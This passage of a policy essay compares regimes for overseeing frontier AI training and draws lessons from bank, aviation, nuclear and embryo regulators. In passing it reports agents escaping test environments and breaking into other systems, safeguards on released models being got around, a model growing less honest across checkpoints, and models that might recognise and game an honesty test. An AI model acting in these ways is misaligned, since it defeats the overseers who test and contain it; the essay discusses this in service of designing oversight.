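The strictest rule requires a company to get approval before training, as it would for a rocket launch or certain dangerous biological experiments. Rules that require only notification or a risk assessment let training begin unless someone objects, but under an approval rule, an understaffed regulator blocks the run by not answering. A law could make approval automatic after, say, 60 days, but then an understaffed regulator would approve runs that nobody had examined.

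The council might have few applications to review. Belfield estimated in 2024 that each leading company could manage only one or two frontier training runs a year, which would mean five to ten decisions a year for five companies. This estimate excludes the more frequent rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If the council approved only pretraining, it would consent before the company had made many of the most important choices. It could instead approve a plan for all the stages, on condition that the company reported test results at agreed checkpoints and gave notice before departing from the plan.

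All of this depends on finding runs that companies don't declare. Belfield suggests that auditors could collect usage reports from the largest data centres and send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about its work. A government could also restrict purchases of the newest chips to companies that accept oversight.

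Belfield's scheme assumes that the most capable models will continue to need the most computing. Officials use computing as a proxy for capabilities because they can measure it before training, whereas capabilities become clear only afterwards. If developers found ways to build dangerous models with much less computing, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would not cover those models. Belfield accepts that the scheme would then be much less attractive.

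A bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The department would still need a way to inspect training to enforce the ban.

### The European Union

The EU already has much of what S. 2938 would create. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. This is close to the first step of the ladder, although a company can notify the Commission late if it is late to learn that it will cross the threshold.

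Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Act lets it request access through the developer's ordinary interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Act doesn't mention weights or checkpoints here, so the Commission may have to argue that its right of access covers them.

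The Commission can then require a developer to comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If a developer refuses to provide information or access, or to take a required measure, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. At S. 2938's minimum rate, fines would take more than four years to reach that amount.

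The Act also created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts, which resembles an advisory version of the council. The panel can formally alert the Commission that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, which can lead to an evaluation. The panel cannot itself demand documents from a company. It has to give the Commission a reasoned request, and the Commission decides whether to pass it on. The Commission also controls penalties.

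The main dispute is over whether the Act applies before a model's release. It exempts "research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) reported that the Commission had asked both companies about their containment and testing after agents escaped test environments and broke into other systems. Some lawyers argued that the exemption covered such testing.

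There are reasonable arguments against the lawyers' reading. Another article of the Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of their models as well as from their sale or use. That duty would be hard to carry out if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although it is debatable whether an accidental escape counts as a test. The lawyers' reading is strongest for a model that a company never sells, because the developer can say that the duties never began. A European court may eventually have to decide. Until then, companies have a credible argument for refusing to discuss the period before release, when full insight would be most useful.

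The Commission is also unlikely to act quickly. Before it fines a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the company can then go to court. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission fined X nearly two years after opening its case. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month.

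### China

China has had a central approval system since 2023. Its Interim Measures for generative AI require companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. The national regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also oversees internet censorship. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed registration, so a central authority can evidently process a large number of models.

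A technical document from February 2024 explains what the assessment involves. Under this document, developers must not use a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or harmful. They must then check the combined training data and the finished model, either themselves or through an outside assessor. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

| Check | Smallest sample | Required result |
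|---|---|---|
| People read training data | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Software scans training data | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model answers test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model gets questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| The model gets questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

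One person could read 4,000 documents of 750 words in about five weeks, and the data would pass if no more than 160 of them were unacceptable. If only 1,000 of Olmo 3's 6 billion documents were faulty, the chance of finding one would be about 1 in 1,500. The check would also catch only faults that readers can recognise, and all the dolphin paraphrases would pass.

Some of the risks that readers must recognise are political. The document lists 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which include inciting people to overthrow the state or damaging the country's image. Discrimination, copyright infringement and false information come later. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials were questioning companies' models on political subjects, and that one company had failed its first attempt without receiving a clear explanation. It passed on its second attempt,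 after a process that took months.

The same process could check for instructions on making weapons or for criticism of the government, with the same sample sizes. A council with access to fine-tuning data would see how a company had shaped its model's political answers, and a government that appointed the council's members might want to use that information. In a democracy, the law should therefore set the grounds for refusal instead of leaving them to the council.

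Chinese officials can also inspect a service and require its provider to explain the sources, size and types of its training data, how staff labelled the data, and how the algorithm works. This can tell them more about training than a test of the finished product would. But the Interim Measures do not apply to companies that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they leave much the same gap in oversight before release as the European and proposed American laws.

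### The United States

No federal statute gives an American agency a general right to inspect frontier training. California has gone furthest among the states. Its SB 53, passed in 2025, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

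Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries cover the period before release, which S. 2938 leaves out. But the company writes the summaries, the state has no general right to the records behind them, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law gives officials no power to stop training or release.

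The FRONTIER Act would create a national system of AI oversight with outside auditors. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) summarises the version that a bipartisan group introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026. Large developers would publish a risk framework and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire independent verification organisations to assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards continuously. An under secretary of commerce would license these auditors and write the detailed rules, but the models themselves would not need a licence.

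Whether that amounts to full insight would depend on the rules for what auditors could see, which the under secretary would write after the bill became law. The sponsors also want uniform national standards instead of differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A draft from June would have overridden state AI laws for three years. One safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A weak national law would not make up for losing California's reports on internal use.

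Meanwhile, the executive branch used export controls to stop a model without any of this. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for federal agencies to assess developers' models. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Later that month, after researchers had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the Commerce Department told the company that it would need export licences for them. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls directly to a model's weights.

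The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that particular exports require a licence. Officials can send one without first publishing a rule or consulting anybody. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions…* (2026), Anthropic had to withdraw the models on 12 June, ten days after the order, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare describes the combined result as a licensing system in practice.

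This is the fastest intervention by any of the governments considered here, and the government that made it had no statutory right to see how Anthropic had trained the models. Officials could act on a finding about the finished product because export law gave them broad discretion. That discretion should worry anyone who wants a council to be accountable. Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the judicial review that applies to other agencies, so a company that thinks it has been singled out has few ways to challenge the decision. The letter's legal basis also did not require the department to treat a rival's model with the same weakness in the same way.

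The position of the body that would do most of the government's testing is also uncertain. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division. Who receives those officials' findings first matters a great deal if the findings can lead to a withdrawal.

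The commitments in the White House Accord, which companies signed in September 2026, are voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed in early December on dates for carrying them out. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and an independent committee of each board should aim to meet by the same date to review compliance. No date applies to the auditors' actual work, so a company could meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

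A voluntary promise can have legal consequences. If an AI company announced an audit and then obstructed it, the Federal Trade Commission could charge the company with deception, as it did Facebook in 2011. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, warns companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. The advice is good, but it also gives companies a reason to promise as little as possible.

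### The United Kingdom

Britain's AI Security Institute has almost no legal powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that the institute is not a regulator and depends on voluntary cooperation. Companies don't have to show it new models before release, tell it about incidents, or act when its assessment of a model differs from theirs.

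The committee identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The most relevant to a council are the lack of statutory powers to access models, independent checks on safety claims, adequate controls on training and internal use, and any power to restrict or halt deployment. The other gaps include the lack of compulsory incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and special safeguards for irreversible releases, such as those of open-weight models. The committee also wants ministers answerable to Parliament to define, with advice from experts, which harms and risks are acceptable. This division of work would be sensible for a council too, because it can learn from training records how likely a harm is, but not how much of it a society should tolerate.

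Creating one British body would involve some reorganisation as well as new powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that many regulators deal with some of the harms from AI but that none coordinates the others. A harder problem is that American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models. Parliament could make access to training records a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a company might then release its model there late or not at all, which it could not easily do in the EU or the United States.

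On 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, moved towards the committee's position. He set out four principles in a hearing that a committee member published as *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). One principle was that independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs", should be able to check how developers manage risks. Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation and did not announce a bill. When Byrne raised Anthropic's redactions of METR's evidence, Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene.

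### Who can see training and who can stop it

The table compares the regimes with S. 2938, leaving aside what companies choose to show.

| Regime | What officials can see of training | What they can stop | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Documents and source code on request, subject to the dispute over research | Sale or use of a model in the EU | No fixed limit, with a hearing before any fine |
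| China | Explanations of data and algorithms, and results of sample checks | Public release in mainland China | Months for registration |
| US government | No general right to see it | Exports of a model | Ten days from the June order to the withdrawal |
| California | Published plans, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Nothing directly | 15 days or 24 hours for incident reports |
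| UK | No general right to see it | No general power over frontier models | Not applicable |
| S. 2938, if passed | Code, data, weights and details of training | Release, if the developer withholds material | No deadline for tests |

None of these regimes includes an express power to halt a training run. If a council found that a model was becoming less honest from one checkpoint to the next, as the researchers did with o3, the council could at most threaten to block the model's release. That threat might be enough for a company that planned to sell the model soon, but it would matter much less to one that mainly wanted the model for its own research.

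A temporary stop order would be the quickest way to fill this gap. A council could pause a training run for perhaps two weeks on reasonable suspicion, and would then need a court to extend the pause. The company could resume from its latest checkpoint, so it would lose time while its chips sat idle, but not its whole investment. A permanent ban should require much stronger evidence.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

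An American council would face two constitutional objections in particular. The first is that a company's training methods are its property. *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) concerned a law that required pesticide makers to submit research data to the government before they could sell their products. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government may owe compensation if it takes them. Between 1972 and 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for certain data, so disclosing data submitted in those years could count as a taking. After 1978, the law stated how officials could use and disclose the data. Monsanto had no claim over what it submitted after that, because it knew the terms and accepted them in return for permission to sell.

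The decision favours a council that states its terms in advance and makes access a condition of selling a model. It helps less with models already on sale. The Court narrowed the argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it held that permission to sell raisins, unlike permission to sell dangerous pesticides, is not a special benefit for which the government can demand part of the crop. A frontier model that can find and exploit security flaws looks more like a pesticide, but a company would certainly argue that its model should be treated like raisins.

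Compensation would not help much if the secrets reached a rival or a thief. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, but S. 2938 contains no specific rules for storing weights. A council could reduce the risk by inspecting most material on the company's premises, as METR did at Anthropic, and taking away only its own notes and results. This would also weaken any claim by the company that the government had taken its property.

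The other objection is that the First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak. A 2022 California law required large social media companies to file public reports twice a year on how they defined and moderated hate speech, extremism, disinformation and similar categories. X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they forced companies to express views on controversial subjects. California settled in 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

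A council that made developers publish an explanation of how their models handle hate speech or political controversy would face similar legal problems. It would have a better case for demanding facts, such as the number of security incidents or the results of a test, and a better case still if it collected records in confidence during an inspection. But if the council blocked a model's release because it disliked the model's political answers, the company could argue that this was censorship, even if the council hadn't forced it to publish anything. An American council would have a much stronger legal case if it could block or delay models only over dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control.

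## How have expert overseers performed in other fields?

Regulators in banking, aviation, nuclear energy and embryo research already have some of the powers an AI council would need. Their failures are much better documented than their successes, because governments hold inquiries after disasters but not after an examiner persuades a bank to drop a plan that would have ruined it. We can therefore learn from these cases in detail how expert oversight fails, but not how often it works.

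### Silicon Valley Bank

American bank examiners have close to full insight into the banks they supervise. They can read a bank's internal reports, question its managers and demand its records. A state regulator and the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), shared supervision of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies. By December 2022, the Fed had 15 full-time staff assigned to SVB, according to its review of its own work.

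SVB had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. The percentage loss is roughly the bonds' duration (the average wait for their payments, in years) multiplied by the rise in rates in percentage points. If rates rise by three points, $100 billion of bonds with a duration of six years lose about $18 billion, more than SVB's capital of about $16 billion. The bank could ignore such losses as long as it never had to sell. But 94% of its deposits were above the government insurance limit, so customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023, SVB announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the state regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

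When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices to fix a problem. That was triple the average for similar banks, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). About 15 concerned computer systems, data and suppliers. Six concerned liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back, and only one concerned interest rates. The findings largely support a witness's statement to the House Oversight Committee (2023) that supervisors had been "plenty assertive", but not about the risks that brought the bank down.

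The examiners had noticed those risks, though. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* records that they saw weaknesses in how SVB managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no finding about them until November 2022. In late 2021, a new team considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but held off because another team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier. The lower rating did not go out until August 2022. Staff then began drafting an agreement that would have committed SVB to improvements, and were still drafting it when the bank failed nearly seven months later. On 1 December 2022, 14 weeks before the run, the team warned senior officials in a memo that clients had taken out $49 billion that year and that SVB might have to sell its bonds at a loss.

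The Fed could have done much more than write to the bank. In 2018, it had stopped Wells Fargo from growing until that bank fixed its problems. The Fed's review attributes the delay at SVB to an approach that was "too deliberative", in which staff kept gathering evidence and waited for everyone to agree. Staff told the reviewers that since 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. The Fed was also short of staff. Between 2016 and 2022, its supervisory staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

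A review the Fed commissioned from the consulting firm Starling disputes part of this account. *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* (Once, 2026) reports the review's preliminary conclusion that staff knew or should have known about the bank's weaknesses by March 2022. Examiners believed that doing nothing was personally safer than acting and being wrong. The review found that a 2018 law loosening the rules for such banks did not cause the delay, whereas the Fed's own review had partly blamed how the Fed carried out that law. According to EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision overhaul after SVB failure* (2026), Starling's second interim review found that supervisors had taken substantial action, but that divided authority between the Fed's board in Washington and its regional banks kept that action from working.

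Neither review is fully independent. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that Fed staff wrote the first one with hindsight and in under seven weeks. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators wrote that Starling appeared to have deep connections to Randal Quarles, the official who designed the looser rules. The Fed has not released Starling's full report, and *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (Campbell, 2026) describes the preliminary findings as an assessment of three earlier government reviews. But both reviews found that supervisors had enough information to worry and were slow to use it, and neither the Fed's staff nor its consultants had an obvious reason to invent that.

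The Fed's checks on its own supervisors did not catch the problem either. Staff in Washington graded the San Francisco office that supervised SVB, and every year from 2019 to 2022 they rated its work on banks of this kind "strong" or "effective". Some of them also took part in the supervision. An AI council would need reviewers who had not helped make the decisions they reviewed.

The Fed now requires examination teams to send senior officials a monthly report on any matter where they were unsure whether to act. A council could easily copy this. The report would let a hesitant inspector raise a concern without accusing a company, and senior officials could not later claim that they hadn't been told.

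One important difference from AI is that examiners could calculate SVB's losses from market prices, whereas no formula can calculate how dangerous a model is. A council's staff would therefore have even more excuses to wait for better evidence. But the council would oversee perhaps five companies, while the Fed divides its attention among many hundreds of banks.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new type of airliner before it can carry passengers in the United States. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, so the law lets it appoint the manufacturer's employees to do some of the checking. Until 2009, the FAA chose these employees at Boeing, and they reported directly to FAA engineers. After that, Boeing chose them, and they reported to a unit inside the company. By the time of the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members,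 and the FAA office overseeing it had a few dozen.

Boeing divided the work of proving that the MAX met the rules into certification plans, each covering a part of the aircraft. For each plan, the FAA decided whether to review the evidence itself or let Boeing's appointed staff do so. It delegated 28 of 87 plans at first and 79 of 91 by November 2016. The review was also narrower than for a wholly new aircraft. The MAX was the 12th derivative of the 737, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), so Boeing needed only an amended certificate, which the FAA granted on 8 March 2017.

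One of the changes was MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically. Boeing added it because the new engines, which were larger and further forward, tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. During development, engineers made MCAS about four times as powerful and extended it to low speeds, but it still relied on a single sensor at a time. In March 2016, a senior Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know that it had been made more powerful and extended to low speeds. Boeing also had a financial reason to play down the differences from older 737s, since it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training.

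In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way in March 2019, killing 157.

The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the most detailed account of what went wrong, found that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator in 2012, and described the result as catastrophic. The FAA's guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Several of the Boeing employees appointed to act for the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the appointed employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

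JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists "conflicted representation" among the five main factors in the House Transportation Committee's report. The term is fair, since Boeing decided the promotions of the people asked to police it. The committee also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, and a lack of openness by its managers. In 2021, Boeing admitted in an agreement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

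Boeing's concealment better explains why the FAA approved the MAX than why it left the plane in service after the first crash. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA had already told airlines to remind pilots how to respond to a malfunction, and it let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, China grounded the MAX within a day, and most other countries followed before the FAA did on 13 March 2019. By then the FAA had had the estimate for three months, and nobody disputed its power to ground the plane.

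Delegation can work. Democratic staff wrote the House report, and an expert committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary, a Republican appointee, had concluded in January 2020 that the FAA followed its procedures and that delegation was a sound system. US airlines also had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and the FAA delegated heavily throughout. Congress seems to have been right in December 2020 to keep delegation but require the FAA to approve the people Boeing chose and make it illegal for managers to interfere with them.

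An AI council would be tempted to delegate too, because most people who understand how frontier models are trained work for the companies that train them. It might, for instance, rely on the internal safety teams that six companies agreed to form under the White House Accord. If it did, it should at least appoint the team members itself, talk to them without their managers present, and repeat some of their tests.

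Aviation is an imperfect guide for AI because its engineers have decades of accident data and agree that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Others could therefore demonstrate that Boeing's staff were wrong about MCAS. If an AI developer's staff decided that a model was honest enough, nobody could yet check their judgment against a comparable number.

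### Nuclear inspectors in Iraq

Iraq agreed not to build nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and it let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, check that it was complying. Inspectors visited regularly and found nothing seriously wrong. In November 1991, after the Gulf War, a British minister conceded in a written answer (Hansard, 1991) that Iraq had got around the inspections while trying to develop a nuclear weapon.

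The inspectors' main method was bookkeeping. They took the amount of nuclear material at a site at the start of a period, added what had arrived, subtracted what had left, and compared the result with what they could count at the end:

material unaccounted for = starting stock + receipts − removals − final stock

If the answer was close to zero, allowing for measurement error, nobody had diverted the material. Iraq's answers were satisfactory because it left most of its declared material alone and built a separate programme. It set out to enrich uranium at sites the inspectors had never heard of, such as Tarmiya and Sharqat, and to design a weapon at Al Atheer. It also did some of the work in buildings that inspectors had no arrangement to enter at Tuwaitha, a research centre they visited routinely.

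The IAEA's agreement with Iraq covered all nuclear material in the country, and the agency could request a special inspection outside declared sites. But it had never used this power to visit an undeclared site, and it had no good evidence of where to look. According to an article published by the IAEA, there had been years of speculation in the press but no hard information, and national governments held the little that was known.

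Defeat in the war changed both of these things. In April 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and governments began to pass them intelligence, including information from an Iraqi defector. Iraq still tried to hide the programme. According to FAS, an American association of scientists, Iraq buried enrichment equipment, dug it up again and moved it between sites by convoy. When inspectors found it at a military camp, guards refused to let them in. The inspectors photographed trucks leaving by a back entrance, and Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. The guards' refusal would probably have stopped an overseer that lacked the Security Council's backing.

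In May 1997, the IAEA's members agreed on a permanent remedy called the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including research on making nuclear fuel, uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, and trade in specialised equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit any of these places with 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They can also wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which reveal whether anyone has enriched uranium nearby. A country may cover commercially sensitive equipment during a visit, provided the inspectors can still answer their question. AI companies could reasonably ask a council for the same arrangement.

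IAEA inspectors can now look for undeclared nuclear activity, but only in countries that accept the Additional Protocol. By September 2021, 132 countries without nuclear weapons had ratified it, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. Iran, whose programme worried other governments most, applied the protocol provisionally from 2016 but stopped in February 2021. Libya had not accepted the protocol when it was secretly buying enrichment equipment, and the IAEA learned about that programme only when Libya gave it up in 2003.

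Inspection has worked much better with willing countries. SIPRI (2023), in an account by a former inspector, describes how South Africa announced in 1993 that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, and then invited the IAEA to visit every site involved. The inspectors had to reconstruct a finished programme from its remains and records, which is roughly what a council would have to do with a model a company had already trained. But South Africa wanted the inspectors to succeed, so its case is limited as evidence about less willing companies, as is METR's experience at Anthropic.

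Brundage and colleagues suggest checking a company's use of computing power against its declared training runs, which is bookkeeping of the same kind. This check would miss anything in a data centre the council did not know about, so the council would also need to check the company's electricity bills, chip purchases and rental contracts.

Nuclear material is easier to police than AI in most other ways. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a first bomb, so it knows roughly how much it is looking for. Enrichment plants are large and leave traces that inspectors can detect years later. By contrast, a thief could copy a model's weights onto a few hard drives without anything going missing, and a company could fine-tune a model for a dangerous purpose on a small fraction of its chips. A council might detect a large undeclared pretraining run, but probably not a small amount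 of undeclared fine-tuning.

### Embryo research in Britain

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) is the closest of these bodies to the proposed council. It has appointed members, decides individual cases, and deals with a science that many people find alarming. Parliament created it in 1990, twelve years after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born. Creating or using a human embryo outside the body without an HFEA licence is a crime.

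The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* requires experts to be a minority on the board of the UK's fertility regulator. The health secretary appoints every member, and the chair and deputy chair cannot be doctors or people who work with embryos or fund research on them. At least a third but fewer than half of the other members must come from these groups. On a board with 12 ordinary members, four or five would be professionals, enough to explain the science but too few to outvote the rest. The UK government's *Member of the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority information pack for applicants* states that anyone who counts as a professional cannot apply for a lay post.

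Scientists who want to do research on human embryos in the UK must apply to the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) for a licence for each project, usually for up to three years. They must show that the research serves a purpose listed in the law, such as understanding a serious disease, and that they can't do it without embryos. Outside experts review the proposal, and inspectors visit the laboratory. The HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) provide for a Licence Committee of members and an Executive Licensing Panel of staff, which handles more routine decisions. No licence can allow scientists to grow an embryo for more than 14 days. Parliament set this limit, so the HFEA doesn't have to settle the underlying moral question each time.

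The HFEA has often approved controversial work without losing public support. In February 2016, less than five months after the application, it allowed a team in London to edit genes in human embryos, which was probably the first such approval by a national regulator. It moved much more slowly on mitochondrial donation, a form of IVF that uses a small amount of a second woman's DNA to prevent inherited disease. Expert panels reviewed the evidence four times between 2011 and 2016, and in 2015 Parliament voted to permit the technique. The HFEA licensed a clinic in 2017 and has since decided each patient's case individually. In July 2025, doctors reported the first eight births. Opponents had plenty of chances to object, and elected politicians decided whether to allow the technique at all.

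The HFEA's record on routine supervision of fertility clinics is less impressive. After a court case in 2013 revealed mistakes in the forms that determine who a child's legal parents are, the HFEA asked clinics to check their files. Of 109 clinics, 51 found problems. The judge who dealt with the resulting cases in 2015 wrote of "widespread incompetence" and questioned whether the HFEA's regulation or its powers were adequate. The HFEA had licensed and inspected all these clinics, and its inspectors could have read the forms at any time. This suggests that an overseer can handle a few closely watched decisions well and still do a poor job of checking routine paperwork.

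Opponents of embryo research complain that the HFEA almost never refuses an application. Refusals are rare partly because scientists tend not to submit proposals they expect to fail, and they revise others in response to questions. Some scientists and doctors find the HFEA slow and bureaucratic. Ministers announced in 2010 that they would abolish it and give its work to other regulators, largely to save money, but they dropped the plan in 2013 after a consultation.

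The HFEA itself complains that the law is out of date. Its *Authority meeting minutes* (2022) record its plan to propose changes, and in 2023 it asked for powers such as fines. At present it can attach conditions to a clinic's licence, or suspend or revoke the licence. These are drastic measures against a clinic full of patients, so the HFEA has little to use against one that is merely careless. A council whose only sanction was to block a model would have a similar problem.

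Conflicts of interest are also hard to avoid in a small field. The same minutes list three people with posts at licensed clinics. Two of them serve as the "person responsible", who is legally accountable for what the clinic does. Their knowledge is valuable, and the lay majority limits their influence, but they help to run a body that regulates their employers and their employers' competitors.

AI training would be harder to license in this way. The HFEA oversees only a few dozen research projects at a time, and an inspector can easily tell whether an embryo is more than 14 days old. The scientists are not competing for a market worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so they can tolerate a five-month delay, which is longer than many AI models stay at the frontier. Most importantly, the public had argued about embryos for years before Parliament set the 14-day limit, and no legislature has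 yet agreed on anything so definite for AI.

### What the successes and failures have in common

The four overseers differed less in expertise than in where their evidence came from and in what happened if they did nothing.

| | Bank supervision | Aircraft certification | Nuclear inspection before 1991 | Embryo research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gathered the evidence | Examiners, partly from the bank's own reports | Largely Boeing's staff | Inspectors, at sites Iraq had declared | Applicants, outside reviewers and inspectors |
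| Who could stop the activity | The Fed and the state regulator | The FAA | The Security Council | The HFEA |
| What happened if the overseer did nothing | The bank carried on | The plane could not enter service before approval, but kept flying afterwards | The programme carried on | The research remained illegal |

The Fed's examiners could easily put off acting because the bank stayed open while they debated, whereas the HFEA can take its time over new research because the scientists have to wait for its approval. The FAA could also take its time until it approved the MAX in March 2017. Once the plane was in service, grounding it meant admitting a mistake and disrupting airlines. A council would likewise find it much easier to withhold approval from a new model than to withdraw one that millions of people were using, so it should do its most careful work before release. But the power to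 approve does little good if the applicant supplies all the evidence, as the FAA found with MCAS.

Overseers who relied on what a company or country declared, as PwC did at Facebook, missed what it chose to leave out. Overseers did better when a defector, a foreign government or an employee told them where to look. A council would therefore need a way for engineers to contact it confidentially, even if it already had access to every file. The Boeing staff who knew about the simulator test were supposed to be that channel, but it failed because Boeing controlled their careers.

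It also helps to decide in advance which results will lead to which actions, though this can backfire, as it did with SVB. Under the Fed's rules, a deficient rating creates a presumption that supervisors will take enforcement action. SVB's examiners were not sure they could justify that rating, so they postponed it, and the rule only moved their hesitation from the enforcement to the rating. A trigger is harder to evade if it depends on a measurement, such as the age of an embryo, rather than a judgement. Even then, the overseer has to do the measuring, because the institution being overseen may alter the method, as SVB did when it changed the assumptions in its own risk models after they gave unwelcome results.

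An AI council could set a trigger of this kind by running an honesty test on agreed checkpoints and requiring a pause if a model broke more than a certain share of its promises. The company would then have a reason to train its models to pass that test, and the models might recognise it. So the council would have to keep the test secret and replace it regularly, which bank examiners and embryologists have never had to do with their measurements.

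## Would one central council do better than several bodies?

Failures in banking and aviation support opposite answers. According to the Fed's consultants, divided authority weakened the Fed's response to Silicon Valley Bank. The 737 MAX had one lead regulator because most other countries accepted the FAA's approval, but those countries could still ground the plane before the FAA did. A single AI council would not have to share authority, but no other body could act if it hesitated.

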